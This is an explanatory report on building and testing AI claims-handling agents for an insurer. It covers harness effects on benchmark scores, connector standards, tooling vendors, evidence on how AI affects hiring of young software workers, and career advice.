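The harness can matter as much as the model. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four general-purpose harnesses, and also tested Claude and GPT in their developers' own harnesses. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, which model did better depended on the harness. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of the tasks in a harness called OpenHands and 30% in a simpler one called PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI.

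Claude's 27-point gap is well beyond the margin of error of about 17 points for two separate sets of 63 tasks. GPT's 11-point gain is within that margin, so it could be chance. The true margins are probably narrower, because both models did the same tasks in each harness. The way each harness handles errors explains part of the differences. PI sets no time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs across two sets of tests hung on a command that never finished. GPT usually set its own time limits. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action, which cut off many runs by the model Kimi K3.

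A developer's own harness wasn't always the best one for its model. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three sets of tests, but OpenAI's Codex never did so for GPT. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming test in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

Harness effects aren't always this large. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents that reuse neuroscience data and found no significant effect from changing Claude's harness, although GPT did worse in the alternative one. Newer models and better instructions helped more than changing the harness. The insurer can't tell from someone else's test which harness will suit its claims, so it has to test them on its own cases.

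Gateways can also cause problems if they switch models without notice. Li and colleagues sent all their requests through the OpenRouter marketplace, but turned off automatic switching between suppliers to keep it from affecting the results. If the insurer wants a backup model for outages, the trace should record which model handled each claim, and the backup should pass the same tests.

The best-known standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A connector describes what a system can do in a format that any compatible agent can use. If the insurer had three agents that each needed the same ten systems, engineers might have to write 30 separate links. With MCP, they could write ten connectors and make each agent support the protocol. MCP doesn't determine which records an agent may open, so the insurer still has to set permissions.

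A sandbox is most useful when an agent writes and runs its own code, for example to add up a long list of damaged goods. The code can run in a temporary environment without internet access or a connection to the payment system. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also let agents make changes in a sandbox, and applied those changes to the live system only after automatic checks.

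### Who builds these tools

In large companies such as The Hartford, a platform team often runs the shared tools. Anthropic found that evaluations worked best when a dedicated team maintained the shared software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tests. At The Hartford, engineers would run the testing system and claims handlers would write test cases.

Companies can also buy tools or use open-source ones. Braintrust and LangSmith are commercial products for testing and tracing. Langfuse is an open-source product with similar features that a company can run on its own machines. Harbor runs agent tests in isolated environments. Model developers supply kits for building harnesses, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK.

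Even so, 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed built their own agent software instead of using an outside framework. They wanted it to fit their existing systems, found the basic loop easy to write, or had security rules against certain outside software. In the wider survey, 61% of deployed systems used a framework, so the interviewed teams may have been more experienced than most. Better frameworks may also have changed some teams' minds since 2025.

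There is very little hiring data on this work. The best available is Heavybit's undated sample of 31 postings for AI engineers at 21 companies. Agents appear in 71% of the postings, evaluations in 61%, the LangChain framework in 29% and MCP in 16%. Even if the sample was random, the figure for evaluations has a margin of error of about ±17 points because the sample is so small. It is still reasonable evidence that employers expect AI engineers to know how to test their work. But it doesn't show how many people do this full time, so it can't confirm Ng's forecast of specialists in evaluations and harnesses.

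Pay in the sample ranges from $130,000 to $150,000 for entry-level jobs and from $160,000 to $300,000 for senior ones. Only one of the postings (3%) was for new graduates. Much of this work resembles older jobs in software testing and operations, so "developer tools" and "reliability" are also useful search terms.

### What the model developers have taken over

Model developers are adding many of these tools to their own products. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a start-up founded in 2024 whose open-source software tests AI applications (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo into Frontier, its platform for running agents inside companies (OpenAI, 2026), and said it would keep improving the open-source version (SecurityWeek). Ten days later OpenAI announced a deal for Astral,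 which makes tools for the Python programming language, and said the team would join Codex (Bloomberg, *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding*, 2026).

Model developers also discontinue tools. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its evaluation service and its visual Agent Builder on 30 November. It directed evaluation customers to Promptfoo and offered the Agents SDK as one replacement for Agent Builder. It is also ending self-service fine-tuning. Existing customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027, and their fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models.

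An insurer that had kept its tests only in OpenAI's service would have had six months to move them. Insurers should therefore store test cases, instructions and traces in ordinary files that they control, which also makes it easier to switch providers.

Independent vendors are responding by selling more kinds of tools. Langfuse, for example, has added a gateway to its tracing and testing products. General-purpose tools such as the basic agent loop, tracing and standard connectors are the easiest for a developer to copy because every customer needs roughly the same thing.

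A developer would find it much harder to supply the insurer's 500 checked claims, its approval limits or its connection to a 20-year-old policy system. The insurer's own staff also have to decide whether a leak that lasted three weeks counts as slow, because a testing product doesn't come with that answer. They have to write their decision into a test, which they can reuse with whichever model or tool comes next.

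## Judging the outlook for people who build with language models

The insurer needs people to build, test and secure its claims agent now. It is less clear whether it will still need them in 2028, or whether a newcomer can get one of these jobs. American data show fairly clearly that young people have more trouble than before getting into occupations where AI is useful, but not how much of that trouble AI has caused. The best payroll data also end in June 2026, before the strongest current models came out.

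### What each kind of figure measures

| Figure | Question it answers | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | What do employers say they want? | Treating each posting as one hire |
| Hires | How many people get in? | Forgetting that companies hire less when fewer people quit |
| Employment | How many people have the job? | Assuming that a fall means layoffs |
| Pay | How scarce are these workers? | Looking only at base salary, which leaves out stock and bonuses |
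| Enrolment | What do students expect? | Expecting an immediate effect on the number of graduates |

Suppose the insurer has 100 programmers and ten leave each year. If it hires only six replacements, it has 96 programmers a year later and has laid off nobody. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter that expects AI to spread slowly, argues that companies have good reason to adjust this way. Layoffs are expensive and lose people who know how the company works, while normal turnover shrinks a team within a few years. A lack of layoffs is therefore weak evidence that AI has had no effect.

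Several things other than AI could have reduced hiring in software around the time ChatGPT arrived in November 2022. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, when interest rates were low. A tax change in 2022 stopped American companies from immediately deducting software development costs. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, also points to remote work, which can slow learning on the job and so make beginners less valuable to employers. A simple comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT therefore can't isolate AI's effect, so researchers instead compare occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, or junior workers with senior ones.

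### The gap for young workers

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then divided them into five groups.

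Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

**Gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%**

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell by 11%, leaving it 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by 6%. The gap comes from weaker hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them. Base pay has changed little.

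Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and checked whether other differences between them could explain the gap.

| Difference taken into account | Gap for ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

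Education makes the largest difference. Graduates might be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so education could be part of how AI affects these jobs. With all three factors included, the margin of error is about 11 points, and the gap could be zero.

The size of the gap also depends on the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, it is only 2.2 points in a large government survey, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data. But in professional, information and financial services, the two gaps are similar, at 21 and 23 points. The result is therefore more reliable for jobs at software companies or insurers than for the economy as a whole.

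The best evidence that AI is involved is that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly ask Claude to do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly use Claude to help them work. Interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, so programmers alone don't explain it.

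Government payroll records give some independent support. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because companies hired fewer of them. The measure is rougher because it ranks industries instead of occupations, so a young receptionist at a software company counts as exposed.

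Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% from 2024. This may not be separate evidence, because Brynjolfsson helped write the previous year's edition of the *AI Index* and the figure could come from the same payroll data.

### The case against an AI explanation

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) think interest rates are the more likely cause. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their arguments don't depend on Google's data. They point out that nearly half of the fall in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when few companies were making serious use of language models. Even in late 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months. Job postings in the occupations most exposed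 to AI had peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released.

They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. If an occupation has ten workers of each age from 22 to 65, its 22–25 group has 40 people. If employers then hire nobody and lay off nobody for a year, that group shrinks to 30, because ten workers turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

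This effect can last for years. If employers permanently cut hiring from ten 22-year-olds a year to eight, the group shrinks by two a year for four years, from 40 to 32. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) replies that interest rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The researchers' August update adds that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The ageing effect makes that second point weaker than it seems, because a single drop in hiring in 2022 could still have been reducing the number of young workers in early 2026. That reduction should end by 2027. If the gap is still widening late that year, the 2022 drop can't be the reason.

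Pandemic over-hiring explains part of the fall, but probably less than half. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019.

### Whether employers have turned away from beginners

Job postings should show whether employers now want fewer juniors, but four studies of the same collection of postings, from Lightcast, disagree.

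The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) found little sign of a separate AI effect. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, by Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, studied 368 million postings and found that postings in occupations exposed to AI fell about 8.6% relative to others, with no change in the mix of junior and senior jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell together, and that junior postings stabilised sooner.

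*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) focuses on software developers. In the year after ChatGPT's release, developer postings that asked for three years' experience or less fell 14–15% relative to those that asked for more. The relative fall was smaller in related technical occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering.

Different definitions of "junior" may explain part of the disagreement. Westby and colleagues found that employers mostly kept the same job titles and asked for more experience. Iscenko and Curto Millet used Lightcast's labels, which draw on titles and job descriptions. An advertisement for a "junior developer" with four years' experience could count as junior in one study and senior in the other.

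*Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank study by Liu, Wang and Yu, compared occupations that are similarly exposed to AI but differ in how easily AI could replace the workers. They found that postings for the more replaceable occupations fell by 12% on average, and by about 20% where the job didn't require much experience. The effect grew from 6% in the first year to 18% in the third, which fits the gradual spread of AI better than it fits a rise in interest rates that ended in 2023.

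Khosravi and Elaine Liu's *Generative AI and Firm Hiring Demand* (2026) extends the evidence beyond the United States, with 77.8 million postings from 186 countries between 2021 and mid-2025. According to LinkUp, which supplied the data, the paper found that exposed companies cut the share of jobs that are easy to automate and asked more often for communication and judgement. LinkUp says companies changed what they hired for more than how much they hired. But in rich countries, the chance that an exposed company posted any job in a given quarter also fell by more than ten percentage points.

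LinkUp's count of entry-level listings fell from about 55,000 in 2024 to under 20,000 in early 2026, well after interest rates rose. But even at their peak, these listings made up less than 1% of the total, so most junior jobs must have been in other categories. Employers may also have stopped using the "entry-level" label.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used the employment histories of 65 million people at more than 280,000 American companies. They identified companies that had adopted generative AI by finding job advertisements for people to integrate it into the business. Junior employment fell at those companies, while senior employment did not. It may therefore be hard to find a first job at a company that hires AI engineers, although early adopters could differ from other companies in many ways.

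The number of programmers is still growing. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, found that growth has been about three percentage points a year slower since ChatGPT's release, after adjusting for how the industries that employ programmers have fared. Over three years, that adds up to about 9% fewer programmers than if the earlier trend had continued. The method can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that affected programmers in particular.

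More recent postings look better. Software postings on Indeed, nearly half of which now mention AI, rose 14% in the year to April 2026 while the overall job market was weak. If postings had first fallen to half their 2022 level, this rise would bring them back to only 57% of it. In Burleigh (2026), *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing…*, Indeed's Svenja Gudell says developers who know AI earn a premium while traditional developers are having more trouble finding work. Layoffs in the information sector have doubled in a year, to 2.4%, and Indeed attributes part of the increase to AI.

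Demand for experienced people who can build with AI is probably growing, and a first job in software is harder to get than it was in 2022. The evidence for both claims is good. The evidence that AI is a major reason first jobs are harder to get is moderate, and it has become stronger because the gap has lasted longer than the other explanations can account for.

### Fewer beginners now, fewer experienced people later

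Students seem to have noticed. Undergraduate enrolment in American computing programmes fell by more than 12% in fall 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by Business Standard. Over two years, enrolment has fallen by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes. These totals cover every year of study, so the number of new students has probably fallen by much more than 12%, unless many existing students changed subject.

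Hiring fewer beginners will reduce the supply of experienced engineers slowly. Suppose employers have hired 15% fewer beginners each year since 2023 than they did before, and a career lasts 40 years. By 2028 there would be 15% fewer engineers with up to five years' experience, but the whole workforce would be only about 2% smaller. A shortage would therefore appear first among people with roughly three to seven years' experience, whom employers often want for building agents. Fewer graduates from about 2029 onwards would make the shortage worse.

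No single company has much reason to prevent this. If the insurer spends two years training a beginner, a competitor can hire that person in the third. Westby and colleagues warn that companies could gain productivity now and run short of senior engineers later. Stanford HAI also cites evidence that relying heavily on AI can slow the development of skills, so beginners who do get hired may learn less.

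All of this matters only if companies still want experienced engineers in the 2030s. If agents can do that work by then, there will be no shortage of engineers.

### Whether cheaper software means more engineers

Andrew Ng expects AI to create many more engineering jobs than it destroys. In The Batch's *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (2026), he notes that software engineering is the field most affected by AI tools and that hiring there remains strong. He expects many of the new jobs to be at companies that have not usually employed many developers.

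Ng's optimism depends on how much more software people want when it becomes cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage increase in demand for each 1% fall in price. If AI lets each engineer produce g times as much and the price of software falls in proportion,

**new number of engineers ÷ old number = gᵉ⁻¹**

| Output per engineer | Weak demand (e = 0.5) | e = 1 | Strong demand (e = 1.5) |
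|---|---|---|---|
| 26% higher | 11% fewer engineers | No change | 12% more |
| Twice as high | 29% fewer | No change | 41% more |
| Ten times as high | 68% fewer | No change | About three times as many |

The 26% is a productivity gain that Stanford HAI reports for software development. Nobody knows the true value of e. Crane and Soto think strong demand is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to think of new products. An example would be the insurer finding that a small agent for its complaints department, once too expensive to build, had become worth having.

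Some evidence suggests that demand is spreading. PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title* reports that the number of common job titles mentioning AI rose from 264 in 2022 to 822 in early 2026, and nearly two-thirds of them were outside traditional technology fields. But many of these are familiar jobs with new names, such as AI marketing manager, and few involve building software.

Ng also explains why people might exaggerate job losses. AI companies benefit if their products sound powerful, and they can charge more if customers compare the price with a salary. A business software subscription might cost $100 to $1,000 a year per user, but $10,000 seems reasonable for a product that replaces someone who earns $100,000. Other companies would rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit that they hired too many people. These are good reasons to distrust companies' announcements, but they don't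 explain the payroll data, and Ng's teaching business gives him a reason to play down job losses. His other evidence, an unemployment rate of 4.3%, covers the whole economy and reveals little about beginners in software.

### Whether agents will do application work too

The formula assumes that every piece of software still needs an engineer's time. The strongest objection to Ng is that software may stop needing it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks whose answers METR can check.

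If that pace continued, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or seven working weeks, by November 2027. A year later it would be about 2,700 hours, well over a year of one person's work. At the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, when the horizon doubled about every seven months, it would reach only about 290 hours by November 2028. Even a 290-hour horizon would cover most of the individual tasks in building a claims agent.

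Forecasters have tended to be too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and she called her prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so the two aren't directly comparable. Estimates at this length are also uncertain. The 12-hour figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

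If a model succeeds half the time, someone still has to tell which of its answers are right. Models are also weaker where success is hard to define. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matters for AI engineers because designing evaluations is a large part of their job. METR's researchers are demanding judges, though, and an insurer's test claims may need much less originality. METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

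Good tests may speed up the automation of the rest of the job. Once the insurer has 500 closed claims with agreed answers, an agent can change the harness, run the test and keep the changes that improve the score. The *HarnessX* experiments worked this way. The engineer who wrote the test would then have less to build, although someone would still have to decide what a correct answer is.

Some forecasters expect much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project think AI will probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. They base the forecast partly on METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it used to be, mostly because of AI. That estimate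 is uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to three times. If the forecast is right, AI would probably soon be able to do ordinary application work too.

Software postings rose in the year to April 2026, when models were already completing tasks of several hours, so ability alone doesn't determine employment. But at METR's estimated pace, time horizons would have grown about 2.6-fold between June, when the payroll data end, and November. The labour market figures that seem to support Ng therefore date from when agents were much weaker than the ones companies can now use.

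### When model developers sell the application

An application company can lose its market even if customers still want the product, because its supplier may start selling the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic already compete with Cursor in this way. In July 2025 Google hired some key staff from Windsurf, which made a similar coding tool, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology. ByteDance put its Seedance 2.0 video model into its own editing app, CapCut, which has about 736 million monthly mobile users.

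The model developer has a cost advantage over application companies. Suppose an application company spends 40% of its revenue on tokens, and the developer can produce those tokens for a quarter of what it charges. It could then sell the same product for 30% less and earn the same profit per customer. Cursor and Intercom reduce this advantage by training their own models.

Model developers don't always succeed with applications. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its Sora video app, after daily users fell from about a million to under 500,000. Sora reportedly cost $1 million a day to run, or more than $2 per daily user. Investors saw room for independent companies in November 2025, when they valued Cursor's maker at $29.3 billion.

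Competition from model developers probably affects where application engineers work more than how many there are. Someone still has to connect the product to each customer's old systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring forward-deployed engineers to do it.

### What would settle the argument by 2028

| | More software, more engineers | Agents build the applications | Model developers sell the applications |
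|---|---|---|---|
| Software postings | Keep rising | Fall, including those for experienced people | Move from application companies to developers and their partners |
| Young workers | The gap stops widening | The gap widens and reaches people in their thirties | Most first jobs are at customers or service firms |
| The insurer's team | Grows as the company builds more agents | A few people set rules, approve changes and handle incidents | A small team connects and tests bought products |

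The first column fits the employment data best, at least for experienced people, while the second fits the trend in what models can do. It is reasonable to expect that experienced engineers will still be in demand in 2027 and that each project will need fewer of them. The evidence doesn't support a confident forecast in either direction for the end of 2028. Employment of workers aged 30 and over in exposed occupations is probably the most useful number to watch, because interest rates and the ageing effect are less likely to distort it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* publishes employment figures by age and exposure every month.

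### Choices for three people

Studying computing is still reasonable for students who enjoy it, but there is strong evidence that their first job search will be difficult, and they should plan for that. Students who start now will graduate in about 2030 and face fewer competitors than the large class of 2027. This could help them a lot if demand holds up, but no one can forecast demand that far ahead. Combining computing with a second field that is useful on its own, such as insurance, medicine or accounting, is therefore sensible.

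Work experience before graduation is worth more than another AI course. Westby and colleagues found that in the remaining junior postings, employers asked more often for problem solving, communication and attention to detail, and not for specialised AI skills. The fall in junior hiring was also concentrated in large companies and large labour markets, so a smaller employer in a smaller city may be a better place to start. This is one study of the first year after ChatGPT, but acting on it has little downside.

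A software engineer with several years' experience has less reason to worry about the next year. Experienced workers show no gap like the one for beginners, and the number of programmers is still growing. This evidence is a much weaker guide to 2028. The engineer should learn to direct agents now, and look for work that includes deciding what the software should do, agreeing on tests with users and taking responsibility for the result. METR's results suggest that models are weakest at this kind of judgement, although a limit found in November 2026 may not last long.

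When choosing an employer, the engineer can ask what would happen if OpenAI or Anthropic released a similar product next month. A company with its own data, customers and links to old systems should withstand this better than one that sells a general assistant. Contract software firms call for extra care because about 40% of American programmers work in that industry, and its customers may start using agents to do the work themselves, though this is an inference rather than a measured decline. Saving more than usual while pay is high is also sensible, because the faster forecasts could be right.

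The insurer's hiring manager should start with one or two experienced engineers, because a mistake in permissions or payments could cost more than their salaries. A beginner is a good third hire because there are many capable applicants, and if people with a few years' experience become scarce around 2030, the insurer will already have one. A future shortage is plausible but unproven, so it justifies one or two junior jobs but not a large training programme.

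The manager should also check the experience requirement before posting the job. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's model to other companies' software only in March 2023, so hardly anyone has five years' experience of building such products. The manager would learn more from giving candidates a short test, such as finding out why an agent approved ten bad claims. Before approving each new engineering post, the manager can give a current agent several tasks that the team finished last month and have an engineer judge the results. This would take a few days and provide better evidence about the insurer's own needs than any national forecast.
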